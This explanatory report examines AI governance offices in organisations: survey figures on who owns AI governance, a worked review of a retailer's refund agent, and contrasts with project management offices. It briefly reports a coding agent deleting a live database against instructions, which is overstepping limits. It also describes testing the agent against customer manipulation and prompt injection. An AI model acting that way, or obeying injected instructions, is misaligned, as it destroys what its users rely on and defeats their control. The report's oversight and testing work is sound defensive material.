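# AI governance offices inside organisations: whether they reduce deployment risk, and how they differ from project and service management offices

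## What an AI governance office is, and the risks it is meant to reduce

An AI governance office is a permanent unit inside an organisation, with its own staff, that sets rules for the organisation's AI systems, reviews those systems and monitors them in use. Most organisations that create one already have controls such as a security team, privacy lawyers, purchasing checks and internal audit. The question is whether a separate unit reduces deployment risk more than those controls do. Deployment risk is the chance and size of harm from an AI system once people use it or are affected by it.

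The argument for a separate AI governance office usually starts from how widely AI risk spreads. Deloitte, a consultancy that sells advice on the subject, argues that the risk cuts across security, operations, data, compliance, suppliers and finance, so no single function can manage it from end to end. It adds that sharing the responsibility should not blur who is accountable. A sceptic can accept both points and still prefer one named executive and a committee of existing departments. Choosing between these arrangements requires knowing what the office does that other units do not, which is hard to tell from names alone because organisations use job titles and unit names loosely.

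### The office and its neighbours

A board committee consists of directors, who meet several times a year and oversee the company's managers. It may ask for a report on AI risk, but it does not examine the company's AI systems one by one.

A chief AI officer is a single executive whose job usually leans towards growth, so a company can have one and still have nobody who reviews its AI systems. Mint's *Yes, boss! You may soon report to a chief AI officer*, on hiring in India, cites the search firm Longhouse, which tracked at least 50 senior AI appointments over twelve months. Longhouse's chief executive said that pay could exceed a million dollars for leaders who can scale models, build data foundations and drive commercialisation.

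An AI centre of excellence is a team that helps the rest of the organisation use AI by training staff, building shared tools and looking for promising uses. Managers judge it by how much AI the organisation adopts, which gives it a reason to approve systems. Some organisations may house this team and the governance office together to save money, in which case the people who promote a system also assess it.

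An algorithm review board is a committee that reviews algorithms or AI systems, and its members typically have other jobs. It can belong to an AI governance office or exist without one. Between meetings, permanent staff can maintain the AI inventory (the organisation's list of its AI systems, with each system's owner, purpose and risk tier) and monitor systems already in use, whereas a board on its own reviews only what people bring to it.

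A project management office (PMO) sets methods for projects and tracks their scope, schedule and cost. A service management office sets processes for running IT services, such as handling changes, outages and support requests. The AI governance office borrows procedures from both of these older units but looks for a different kind of failure, such as a recruitment system that is delivered on time and within budget, runs for a year without an outage, and still rejects qualified applicants.

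Large organisations, banks especially, often arrange their controls in three lines of defence. The first line is the teams that own a risk because they run the activity that creates it, such as a lending department that uses a credit model. The second line is the functions that oversee those teams and challenge their judgement, such as compliance and risk management. The third line is internal audit, which checks whether the first two do their work. An AI governance office normally belongs in the second line. Its closest precedent is model risk management, an established practice in banks in which people independent of a model's builders validate it. An office easily loses that independence if it builds AI tools itself or reports to the executive in charge of launching them, because it then works as part of the first line.

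### Kinds of deployment risk

One risk is that an AI system makes wrong or biased decisions. In a 2019 *Science* paper, Obermeyer and colleagues examined an algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The algorithm predicted each patient's future cost and treated it as a measure of medical need. Because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. The software worked as its designers intended, and the bias came from their choice to predict cost.

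*Data exposure.* Staff can leak confidential material without any attacker by pasting it into an outside AI tool. *The four AI questions CISOs will hear from the board*, a column in SC Media, cites Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches as finding that 45% of employees now use AI tools on company devices, roughly triple the share a year earlier. Two-thirds of them do so through personal accounts, and the material they most often paste is source code. Much of this use is probably shadow AI, meaning staff use of AI tools that the organisation has not approved. The figures don't measure how often this exposure led to harm.

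*Unauthorised actions by agents.* An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over several steps, for example by running commands or sending messages. In July 2025 a coding agent made by the company Replit deleted a live database belonging to the software investor Jason Lemkin, although he had told it to change nothing. Lemkin recovered the data. The harm in such a case depends more on which systems the agent has permission to alter than on what it writes.

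One risk is legal breach. Air Canada's website chatbot misinformed a passenger about refunds on bereavement fares, and in 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to compensate him. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

Some failures appear only after launch. In a 2021 paper in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, Wong and colleagues tested a commercial model that hundreds of US hospitals were already using to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model missed about two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis at the University of Michigan's hospital. A system can also change after approval. According to the SC Media column, suppliers add AI features to products that a customer's security team has already cleared.

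Existing departments cover these risks unevenly. Security and privacy teams deal with data exposure, and lawyers deal with breaches of the law. Security teams are partly responsible for an agent's permissions, but they may not know whether the business needs the agent to have them. In most organisations outside banking, no department is clearly responsible for biased decisions or gradual failure after launch, so the case for a new unit is strongest for those two risks, at least in theory.

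### What standards and laws ask for

Three documents do most to prompt organisations to set up some form of AI governance. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework has four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Govern underlies the other three. Under it, an organisation should keep an inventory of its AI systems, document who is responsible for which risks, have its executives take responsibility for decisions about those risks, and plan how to retire systems safely. The framework describes these as outcomes and leaves each organisation to decide which people or units will produce them.

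ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, is stricter in form because an outside auditor can certify an organisation against it. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines through which an organisation controls its AI. Top management must assign responsibilities and authority, and the organisation must assess risks, assess the effects of its systems on people, and audit itself. Internal auditors must be objective and impartial, which requires some separation between them and the people whose work they check, but an existing audit department can provide this. The SC Media column describes ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework as the two standards most teams turn to first, but gives no count.

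The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Its bans on certain practices have applied since February 2025. The high-risk duties were due in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). The same amendment bans AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026.

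Once the duties for high-risk AI systems apply, a company that supplies one must run a quality management system that sets out the responsibilities of management and staff. An organisation that uses one must assign human oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it, monitor the system, and keep its logs for at least six months. Public bodies and some private users, such as lenders, must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it.

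None of the three documents requires a separate office, so an organisation can comply through its existing departments, provided that somebody does the work and has the authority to do it. EU data protection law, by contrast, obliges many organisations to appoint a data protection officer and protects the officer from instructions about how to do the job. The AI Act creates no such post inside companies, and the "AI Office" it mentions is part of the European Commission.

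### How common these structures are, and who is accountable

Good counts of AI governance offices are hard to find. The available surveys count accountable executives, security posts, committees or published statements, and an organisation can have any of these without having an office.

The most detailed recent figures come from an October 2026 report by IANS, which sells security research and advice, and Artico Search, an executive search firm. They asked 514 chief information security officers (CISOs) who in their company held primary accountability for AI governance. *About One In Six Companies Say No Executive Owns AI Governance* (Hinton, 2026) breaks the answers down by annual revenue.

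| | Under $1bn (249 CISOs) | $1bn to $10bn (192 CISOs) | $10bn and above (73 CISOs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISO holds primary accountability | 26% | 11% | 7% |
| Chief information officer holds it | 20% | 38% | 18% |
| Board committee on AI ethics or responsible AI fully in place | 9% | 9% | 21% |

In the largest companies, a chief AI officer or head of AI was most often accountable, at 22%. With 73 respondents, that is about 16 companies against 13 for the chief information officer, too small a gap to support a ranking. The CISO's share falls much more clearly as companies grow. Between 15% and 19% of CISOs, depending on company size, said that no single executive was accountable. If the chief AI officer's lead is real, it may create a conflict, because companies often hire for that post to expand the use of AI. The same executive then answers for both how fast AI spreads and whether it is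 safe, so it matters more that any reviewers below that executive are independent.

IANS and Artico also counted heads of AI security. Among the largest companies, 65% had assigned the role to someone, including people who combined it with another job, and 18% had a dedicated post. Among small companies, the figures were 44% and 6%. Infosecurity Magazine exaggerates the gap by comparing the 65% with the 6% and with 9% for mid-sized companies. The 9% also appears to count only dedicated posts. A head of AI security protects systems against attack and leakage, and may have no say over whether a hiring model is fair. Artico recruits for senior security posts, so it has a commercial interest in reporting that new ones are emerging.

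In a smaller survey by the same two firms, of 113 CISOs in April and May 2026, 74% of those optimistic about managing AI risk over the next two years reported clearly defined ownership of AI governance, against 40% of the pessimists (IANS, 2026). However, this confidence is weak evidence of safety. IANS's *CISO data reveals temporary AI risk confidence*, from the same survey programme, reports that 66% had a dedicated AI policy but 71% had not tested their AI systems at all.

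*AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (Sentinella, Fuelle and colleagues, 2025) found no clear best practice on whether the people responsible for AI governance should form their own team or join a broader one. The privacy professionals' association IAPP published the report with Credo AI, which sells governance software. It draws on a spring 2024 survey of more than 670 people in 45 countries and territories, and on case studies of seven companies. Primary responsibility for AI governance lay most often with the privacy function or with legal and compliance, at 22% each, followed by IT at 17%. The survey answers are more than two years old, and the privacy share is probably inflated because the respondents were people a privacy association could reach.

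Executives give a more favourable picture. ITPro's *UK firms sharpen AI governance focus* describes a KPMG survey in which 64% of UK firms placed accountability for AI decisions with top executives or above, and 55% reported a "formal AI management infrastructure". That phrase could cover anything from a staffed office to a policy and a spreadsheet, and KPMG sells help with building such infrastructure.

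Data on company boards come from public documents, mainly the proxy statements that listed US companies send to shareholders before annual meetings. These data are easier to check than survey answers, but they cover only what companies chose to publish, so a board may discuss AI without that being recorded. ISS, which advises investors on how to vote, found in *Mind the Governance Gap* (2026) that 245 of 3,048 US companies (8%) disclosed board oversight of AI and 9% disclosed an AI policy. Larger companies disclose more. ISS-Corporate's *Artificial Intelligence and Governance* gives 22% for the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, in 2025. Wenger's *US AI Oversight Through Three Lenses* reports 54% for the S&P 100, which covers the very largest, in the same year. Wenger works for Glass Lewis, a rival adviser with its own criteria, so company size may not explain the whole difference.

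These figures can vary several-fold depending only on the definition used. According to JD Supra's *ISS Identifies Early Trends in 2026 Proxy Season*, ISS found that 3.2% of S&P 500 companies explicitly named AI as a matter for board oversight in 2023. ISS-Corporate's *Roughly 15 Percent of Large U.S. Companies Disclose Board Oversight of AI* (2024) gives a figure nearly five times as high for filings from September 2022 to September 2023, but it also counted companies that had a director with AI expertise or an AI ethics board.

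Disclosure is rising in both Europe and the US. Castro, Çelikmen and colleagues (2026), in *2026 Proxy Season Global Trends*, also from Glass Lewis, found that around seven in ten large European companies have board oversight of AI. In the Russell 1000, a broader index of large US companies, they found that about 21% have an AI policy, up from 15% a year earlier. Few boards have created a new body to oversee AI. Henderson and Smith (2026), in *Seven Questions Boards Should Ask After the 2026 Proxy Season*, report that 17% of S&P 500 boards have a technology committee and that most companies have added technology matters such as AI to an existing committee, usually audit.

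Companies have been much quicker to disclose AI as a risk than to disclose how their boards oversee it. The Conference Board's *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* (2026) reports that 12% of S&P 500 companies listed AI as a risk in 2023 and 83% did in 2025. ISS-Corporate found that 22% of companies disclosed board oversight in 2025. The gap is partly legal, since US securities rules require listed companies to disclose their material risks, but nothing requires them to describe how the board oversees AI in particular.

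## How an office screens, reviews and follows an AI system

An AI governance office deals with an AI system from the first request to use it until the organisation switches it off. Its staff spend more time on systems that could do more harm. US federal agencies do this work under public rules from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees them for the White House. OMB's *Memo 25-21* (2025) requires them to test, review and monitor their "high-impact" AI systems, meaning those that weigh heavily in decisions about people's rights or safety, and to stop using any that fall short. Microsoft has also described its own procedure at length. Organisations differ in the details, but a full procedure has roughly these steps.

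| Step | Who acts | What they write down |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | The team that wants the system, then an intake officer in the governance office | Request form and an entry in the AI inventory |
| Risk tier | The intake officer | The tier and the reason for it |
| Choice of tests | A reviewer and the team's engineers | Test plan with pass marks |
| Pre-deployment review | A reviewer who did not build the system | Impact assessment with the reviewer's comments |
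| Decision | The executive who accepts the risk, or a board | Signed decision with any conditions |
| Exception | Someone senior to the person asking | Written waiver with an end date |
| Monitoring | The system's owner, with spot checks by the office | Monitoring log and incident reports |
| Re-review after a change | The owner reports the change and the office decides how much to repeat | Change record and revised assessment |
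| Withdrawal | The owner, or the office in an emergency | Retirement record |

To see how the steps fit together, suppose an online homeware retailer wants an AI agent to answer customers, look up their orders and issue refunds. The agent would handle about 1,000 conversations a day. On an average day, 40 customers are due a refund, 30 of them for $50 or less. The retailer buys the underlying model from a supplier and connects it to its own order and payment systems.

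### Intake and the inventory

The team describes its agent on the request form as "a chatbot that answers questions about orders and returns". That is accurate, but it leaves out the payment system. The intake officer's questions have to bring this out:

- What can the system change, send or spend without a person's approval?
- Whose personal data can it read?
- Who supplies the model, and can the supplier change it without notice?
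- What happens to a customer whom it wrongly refuses?
- Which named manager answers for it?
- How would the company serve customers if it had to switch the system off tomorrow?

Once the officer knows about the payment system, the obvious suggestion is an agent that only drafts refunds for a clerk to send. Intake is the easiest time to consider that design, because nobody has built anything yet. Under the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), organisations likewise decide whether a task suits an agent before they set the agent's limits and permissions. The team wants instant refunds, so it keeps its design and accepts a stricter review.

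The officer then enters the agent in the AI inventory with its owner, purpose, supplier, model version and permissions. Mäntymäki, Minkkinen and colleagues (2022) put a central repository with an ID for each system first in their list of operational tasks in *Putting AI Ethics into Practice*. They developed their governance model with companies and tried it out at a large Finnish financial firm. An inventory is most useful when something goes wrong elsewhere, such as when a supplier reports a flaw in its model. The office can then find every system that uses the model and warn the owners the same day.

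US federal agencies must update their inventories at least once a year and publish a version of them, though the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies are exempt. Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026), agencies must report each high-impact use individually. At the Department of the Interior (2025), a coordinator in each bureau manages its AI uses and risk assessments, so the central staff know whom to ask.

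Intake fails when nobody files a request, as happens with shadow AI (tools staff use without approval) and with AI features that suppliers add to existing software. *Designing AI Governance Structures* (Spink and Davis, 2025), a guide from the University of Technology Sydney, recommends a single intake and registration process for every AI use so that no system is left without oversight. That process still depends on people reporting their AI use, so the office also needs to compare its inventory with purchasing records and network traffic.

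### Risk tiers

The intake officer then puts the system in a risk tier. OMB in effect has two tiers. A system is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with legal, material, binding or significant effects on matters such as civil rights, health, safety, or access to housing, credit and jobs. This holds even if a person oversees the decision. OMB also lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact. An official who thinks a listed use doesn't meet the definition must notify the agency's chief AI officer in writing, who can reopen the question at any time.

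The refund agent would probably fall outside this definition, because a refund on a lamp has little effect on anyone's rights. It could still lose the retailer money every day and leave customers out of pocket. A company that copies its tiers from a government's legal categories will therefore miss agents whose risk comes from what they have permission to do.

Screening needs its own criteria and a rule for combining the scores. Suppose an officer scores an AI refund agent from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on five criteria: effect on rights 1, personal data 2, power to spend money 3, contact with the public 3, and lack of human checks 2. The average is 2.2, which would put the agent in the medium tier. If the highest score sets the tier, the agent goes in the high tier. Using the highest score is safer, because a low score for rights doesn't reduce the danger of the agent's access to payments. However,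 this rule sends more systems to full review.

Microsoft also forbids some uses outright, which it calls "restricted". According to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026*, teams check whether an application they want to use falls into this category or a "sensitive" one. Sensitive uses go to reviewers, who decide whether the team must do more to manage the risk.

Teams have a reason to want a low risk tier, since it brings fewer requirements. For FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, reporters asked 28 federal agencies what they had done to meet OMB's requirements by the April 2026 deadline, and not all of them replied. The Department of Energy moved two uses of Microsoft's Copilot products at Oak Ridge National Laboratory from high-impact to not high-impact, which exempted them from the requirements. The Environmental Protection Agency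 did the same with a records management system. Both changes may have been right, since general office software fits the high-impact category poorly. Outsiders can tell a correction from an evasion only if the agency gives its reasons, and OMB requires agencies to publish a summary of each such decision with its justification. The General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal buildings and purchasing, published an inventory with no risk levels, so staff cannot use it to decide which systems to check first.

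### What tiering saves and what it misses

Offices use tiers because reviewers' time is limited. Take an invented office that receives 300 requests a year.

| Tier | Requests | Hours each | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 210 | 1 | 210 |
| Medium | 75 | 6 | 450 |
| High | 15 | 40 | 600 |
| All | 300 | | 1,260 |

Fully reviewing all 300 would take 12,000 hours. If a reviewer has about 1,500 hours a year for this work, tiering cuts the number of reviewers needed from eight to less than one.

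If one in ten low-tier cases is really high-risk, 21 high-risk systems have had only one hour of attention each. The office has fully reviewed the other 15, so more than half of the 36 high-risk systems have not had a full review. Its managers would not notice, because every system recorded as high-tier has had one.

Because the low tier is so large, missed systems outnumber the fully reviewed ones once the error rate in that tier passes about 7% (15 divided by 210). More thorough forty-hour reviews would not catch the missed systems, so the next hour of staff time is probably better spent on the tiering. The missed systems may be less risky than the fully reviewed ones, though, since a system that looks harmless on a form is sometimes a borderline case.

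Suppose a second person spends an hour rechecking each low-tier case, which takes 210 hours, and catches 14 of the 21 errors. Full review of those 14 takes another 560 hours. This raises the total to 2,030 hours, about a sixth of 12,000, and the office now fully reviews 29 of the 36 high-risk systems. Drawing 30 low-tier cases at random each year and reviewing each for six hours takes less time, 180 hours. If one case in ten is wrong and a six-hour review is enough to recognise the error, the office has about a 97% chance of finding at least one. Most of the errors would remain, but finding one would show the office that its tiering has a problem.

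In the year to June 2026, Microsoft supported more than 450 reviews of sensitive uses and nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features. The counts don't include how long each review took or how many systems should have been reviewed but weren't.

### Choosing the tests

The refund agent is in the high tier, so it needs tests for the ways it could do harm. The reviewer and the team's engineers agree on the pass marks before they see any results, because a team that has already seen a 4% error rate is likely to find reasons to accept it.

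| What could go wrong | Test | Pass mark (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| The agent pays or refuses wrongly | Run it on 500 past requests that senior staff have decided | At most 10 disagreements |
| A customer tricks it | Make 300 scripted attempts, such as a false claim that a manager has agreed, or instructions hidden in a photo | No refund |
| It exceeds its limits | Order it to refund $51, then to refund $120 in three parts | The payment system blocks every attempt |
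| It treats customers unequally | Send the same requests in several languages and under different names | Approval rates within two percentage points |
| Staff cannot stop it | Use the stop control in a busy hour | No refund after 60 seconds |

The test of limits checks whether the payment system enforces them. A persuasive customer may talk the agent out of a $50 limit that exists only in its written instructions. The limit holds if the payment system rejects any larger refund from the agent's account, whatever the customer persuades the agent to try. Mondaq's *Singapore's Agentic AI Framework* lists similar controls from the Singapore guidance, including "least privilege" (giving an agent only the permissions its task needs) and limits on what it can write to a database.

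Even if all 300 attempts in the trick test fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 1%, because a common statistical rule of thumb puts the 95% upper limit at 3 divided by the number of trials. At that rate, if ten customers a day tried such tricks, about three a month could succeed. Real attackers also learn from their failures, unlike a fixed test script. The retailer therefore also has to limit the losses a successful trick can cause.

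Because the retailer doesn't own the model, its engineers cannot inspect how it works. OMB requires an agency without access to the code, model or data to use other methods, such as querying the service and observing the outputs, or giving the supplier test data and obtaining the results. Querying the refund agent directly is better here, since the supplier has an interest in good results.

Microsoft has published a case about a similar agent, a Copilot feature that carries out tasks on websites. Microsoft says the team first listed the risks, including privacy risks and prompt injection (text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions). The team then staged realistic attacks, added several layers of protection and released the feature first as a preview, according to the company.

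Tests most often fail because they leave something out. The 500 past requests came from customers dealing with a human clerk, and people may behave differently when they know they can argue with a machine at any hour.

### Review and decision

A reviewer who had no part in building the agent now examines the evidence. Under OMB's rules, this person works inside the agency, reads the impact assessment and identifies concerns or gaps. The assessment covers the system's purpose, its expected benefit over the existing process, the quality of its data, its possible effects on privacy and civil rights, its costs, and a schedule for reassessment. The reviewer's comments go into the document. The person who accepts the risk receives them before deciding and then signs, so that person may disagree with the reviewer but can't later claim to have been unaware of the comments.

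In the refund case, the reviewer notices that the team has measured the agent's error rate, which is 2%, but not the clerks', so nobody knows whether the agent is much better or worse than they are. The reviewer also asks who will approve the larger refunds at weekends.

The quality of a review depends on its evidence, which is selected by the team being reviewed. The review may also come too late to change much, once the team has announced a launch date, or it may be incomplete. NASA told FedScoop that its one high-impact system had the proper guardrails, although the agency's inventory listed the independent review as unfinished.

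The executive or board then has four choices. It could approve the agent as it stands, which would be reasonable if the agent only answered questions. It could send the request back until the team has measured the clerks' error rate. It could refuse, for example if the payment system had no way to enforce a limit. The likeliest outcome here is approval with conditions:

- The agent may refund up to $50 per order and $2,000 a day in total, and the payment system enforces both limits.
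- A person approves any larger refund before the money moves.
- The company logs each conversation, the records the agent looked up, the refund and the name of any approver.
- The duty manager can cut off the agent's access to the payment system, and staff practise this every month.
- Customers know that they are dealing with an AI system, and anyone it refuses can ask for a person.
- The agent starts with 5% of conversations and takes on more only after the office has seen four weeks of results.

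These conditions resemble official advice on agents. Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, recommends limiting an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data, and requiring human approval at checkpoints, in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Singapore launches new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* adds gradual release, continuous monitoring, and telling users what the agent can do and what data it can reach.

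The daily limit is there because a cap on single refunds doesn't cap the total. A customer who found a trick that always worked could collect $50 on hundreds of orders. With the limit, the retailer can lose at most $4,000 over an unattended weekend.

A lower spending cap sends more requests to staff for approval. Ten requests a day exceed $50, and at six minutes each they take an hour to review. If a $20 cap sent staff 30 requests a day, approvals would take three hours, and tired staff would start approving requests without checking them properly. This can happen even with a light load, because people come to over-trust a system that has been reliable (automation bias). According to Computer Weekly, IMDA has warned that more capable agents make the problem worse. The office can measure this over-trust by inserting a few requests that should be refused and counting how many staff approve.

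Conditions also fail when nobody checks them, so each one needs an owner and a date for the office to check whether it still holds.

### Exceptions

In December the sales team asks to raise the cap to $200 for six weeks, because customers are waiting two days for approval. An office without a procedure for such requests will face pressure to approve them by email.

Under OMB's procedure, only an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement, and the officer cannot delegate the decision. The officer must find in writing, for the specific system, that the requirement would increase risk overall or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The agency reports the waiver to OMB within 30 days and publishes a summary. The officer must certify every year that the waiver is still valid. At the National Archives (NARA), the chief AI officer may grant waivers only in "exceptional circumstances",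 according to the National Law Review.

Agencies seem to have used few waivers so far. FedScoop found one at the Department of Energy, for a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that searches documents for lessons learned. The waiver covered the independent review, although the department had classed the tool as not high-impact. Reclassifying or retiring a system may be easier than justifying a waiver.

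Pilots can also bypass the review. OMB exempts a pilot from the minimum practices if it is limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies it. People affected must be able to opt in or out where possible, and the agency must still apply the practices where practicable. A team could call a launch a pilot and never end it, so a pilot needs a maximum number of users and a closing date.

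The office agrees to raise the refund agent's cap from $50 to $100 for six weeks and keeps the $2,000 daily limit. An engineer sets the payment system to restore the $50 cap at the end of that period, so the exception expires even if everyone forgets.

### Monitoring, changes and withdrawal

After launch, the agent's owner monitors its behaviour daily and the office checks a sample. Teams need to design the monitoring before launch so that they have figures from normal operation to compare with. Mäntymäki and colleagues list the design of monitoring and health checks before the system's verification, and the checks themselves after it.

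*Enabling Responsible, Secure and Sustainable Healthcare AI* (Joseph, 2025) gives a simple rule for hospital systems. Software compares each measure with its baseline daily or weekly. If a measure crosses a threshold, the software opens an incident ticket and notifies the people responsible. If the measure concerns safety, the software also restores an earlier version of the system or switches it to shadow mode, where it keeps running but nobody acts on its output. This is one author's illustration and doesn't establish that the rule prevents harm.

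The owner needs a daily alarm for sudden attacks and a weekly one for slow losses. The refund agent normally issues 30 automatic refunds in 1,000 conversations a day, with a standard deviation of about five from chance alone, so a daily alarm set three standard deviations above the average goes off above 46. Someone who tricks the agent into ten extra refunds a day raises the average only to 40, which doesn't set off the alarm on most days. If the owner dismisses the occasional alarm as chance, the extra refunds, at $50 each, cost $15,000 in a month. Over a week, the normal total is 210 and the standard deviation about 14, so the weekly alarm goes off above 253. The 70 extra refunds raise the expected total to 280, which nearly always sets it off. Real refunds vary more than this because of sales and faulty batches, so both thresholds would have to be somewhat higher.

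If the agent starts to refuse refunds that customers deserve, financial alarms miss the error because the refund total falls and the figures look better. Some of those customers give up without complaining. To catch these errors, a clerk has to review a sample of the refused cases each week and decide them again. OMB requires agencies to offer people affected by a high-impact system a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate. Appeals help the office find and correct errors, but only if customers know they can appeal.

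Under OMB's test, a system also needs a new review when an update to it, or to the way people use it, makes earlier evaluations, training or documentation misleading. For the refund agent, a higher cap, a new country or permission to change delivery addresses would all count. A new version of the supplier's model might count too, and the team can check by rerunning the scripted tests, which takes an afternoon. The supplier may not announce a new version, so the contract should require notice and the owner should repeat the tests every month regardless.

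Small changes are harder to catch. A cap that goes from $50 to $60, then $75, then $100 may never trigger a review if the owner compares each version with the previous one. Comparing each version with the last one a reviewer examined avoids this.

The last step is withdrawal. OMB requires agencies to stop using a high-impact system that doesn't meet the minimum practices. By the April 2026 deadline, the Department of Veterans Affairs had 90 high-impact systems in use and had retired another four or moved them back to pre-deployment. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued any use that didn't meet them. To withdraw the refund agent, the owner cancels its payment credentials, keeps the logs, passes open cases to clerks and marks the inventory entry as retired.

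An organisation can realistically stop an agent only if somebody can take over its work. At six minutes each, 1,000 conversations a day take 100 hours, which is a day's work for about 13 clerks. If the retailer has cut its customer service team to four, the duty manager will hesitate to use the stop control even when it works. The office should therefore revisit the intake question about switching the system off tomorrow once a year.

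### Powers and reporting lines

Everything so far assumes that people act on what the office decides. An office with only advisory power can tell the sales director that the agent needs a daily limit, but the director can launch without one. An office that can set conditions can require the limit but cannot stop the launch. Only a veto lets the office do that, which makes the office itself a gate, meaning a point at which an AI initiative may not proceed without a decision by someone with the authority to stop it.

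Teams may bring their plans earlier to an office that can only advise, because it can't block them. A veto gives teams a reason to avoid the office or to describe their system as harmless, though how often they do so is an empirical question. An organisation can also have both kinds of office. Spink and Davis describe how AstraZeneca has a board that reviews and approves high-risk AI uses, and a separate consultancy service that gives teams ethical guidance without immediately imposing a formal review.

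In 2024, under the rules that OMB's current memo replaced, GSA planned for its AI Governance Board to decide on every use that could affect people's rights or safety. The current memo tells agencies to let trained officials accept risk at the "lowest appropriate level". This speeds up decisions, but someone close to the project may end up making them. In the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, through which companies report on their own practices, Microsoft says it will pause the development and deployment of an advanced model if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently reduce.

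An office's veto does little if the team can get what it needs elsewhere. If the IT department issues payment credentials to any team that asks, the refund agent can go live without the office knowing. IT can enforce the veto by issuing credentials only after the office has signed its approval. The office also needs the power to suspend a system after launch, so that it can act when a problem appears.

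The office's position in the organisation affects whether it dares to use these powers.

| The office reports to | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chief information officer | Hears of systems early and can withhold access | The same department often builds and launches them |
| General counsel or privacy officer | Knows the law and is used to assessing risks | May overlook harm that breaks no law |
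| Chief risk officer | Independent of the teams that launch systems | May lack technical knowledge |
| Chief AI officer | Knows the technology | Often answers for spreading AI use |
| Chief operating officer | Has authority across departments | Often runs the operation that wants the system |

Spink and Davis favour a senior executive as the ultimate owner, such as the chief operating, risk or AI officer. They also want the governance body separate from the teams that deliver AI systems, which is hard to reconcile with the last two rows. If the retailer's office reports to the chief operating officer, its objection goes to the person who runs customer service, wants the agent live before Christmas and so has the most to gain from ignoring it.

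A second route to senior leaders can ease this problem. OMB makes each agency's chief AI officer responsible for both promoting AI and overseeing its risks, but it also requires large agencies to have an AI governance board chaired at deputy secretary level, usually the second-highest post. Microsoft's Responsible AI Council, led by the company's president and its chief technology officer, meets quarterly, and the staff who lead the programme also report regularly to a committee of the board of directors. For the retailer, it might be enough to let the head of the office take a dispute to the audit committee without asking permission.

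### Passing lessons on

Three months after launch, 40 customers of the retailer receive the same refund twice. The owner files an incident report, and the office reviews it and finds that the order system updates only overnight. The agent could not see refunds that clerks had issued earlier the same day, so it paid them again. Engineers change the agent to check the payment system directly.

The same fault could exist elsewhere in the company, so the office circulates a report and adds a test to the set that all teams share. In the test, a record changes an hour before the system acts on it. The office also adds a question about how old a system's data can be to the request form. It then searches the inventory for other systems that rely on overnight data and finds an agent that rebooks deliveries. Later teams will get the new test and question even if they haven't read about the refunds.

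Parts of this method exist in practice. Microsoft has written incident response playbooks for 13 topics, and it says it revises its internal standard based on its experience of running AI systems. According to IT Brief Australia, its RAMPART tool turns the findings of staff who deliberately attack its systems into repeatable tests. OMB's memo provides for a council of chief AI officers that develops shared templates and technical resources for agencies. In May 2026 IMDA revised its guidance on agents after industry feedback and added real case studies, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

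An organisation can have all of these and still learn little, because the method depends on people reporting problems. An owner who expects a report to bring a new forty-hour review has a reason to fix the fault quietly, particularly after a near miss that no customer noticed. Evidence is also needed on whether lessons spread between units.

Adding a question to the request form after every incident can eventually make screening less reliable. If there are 20 incidents a year, the form would have 100 more questions after five years, too many to answer in the hour allotted to a low-tier case. Staff would answer carelessly, and more high-risk systems would end up in the low tier. The office also has to delete questions, starting with those whose answers have never changed a tier or a decision.

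## How it differs from a project management office and a service management office

Organisations had offices that could hold up work until someone approved it long before they had AI to govern. Some project management offices (PMOs) can stop a project from entering its next phase, and the people who run IT services can keep a new version of a system from going live. These offices differ from an AI governance office in what they control. A PMO controls a project, which has an end date. A service management office controls a running service, such as a company's email or online checkout. An AI governance office controls a use of AI and its effects on people, including when no project is under way and the service is running normally.

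### What a PMO controls

Many project managers train on the handbook of the Project Management Institute (PMI), a professional association. The handbook, *A Guide to the Project Management Body of Knowledge (PMBOK® Guide)* (2021), defines a project management office (PMO) as "a management structure that standardizes project-related governance processes" and that helps projects share resources, tools and techniques. PMI defines a project as "a temporary endeavor undertaken to create a unique product, service, or result", as quoted in Cleveland State University's *Introduction to Project Management*.

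PMI's *A Guide to the Project Management Body of Knowledge (PMBOK® Guide)* (2026) now describes the PMO as having moved from standardising methods to being a "customer-oriented partner" that delivers value. In Herrera's *Evolution of "Project" Definition*, an online discussion of the new edition, Thomas Walenta doubts that a temporary team can be accountable for value, because value comes from using what a project delivers, and by then the team has disbanded. Most harm from an AI system also comes from its use, when the project team is no longer accountable.

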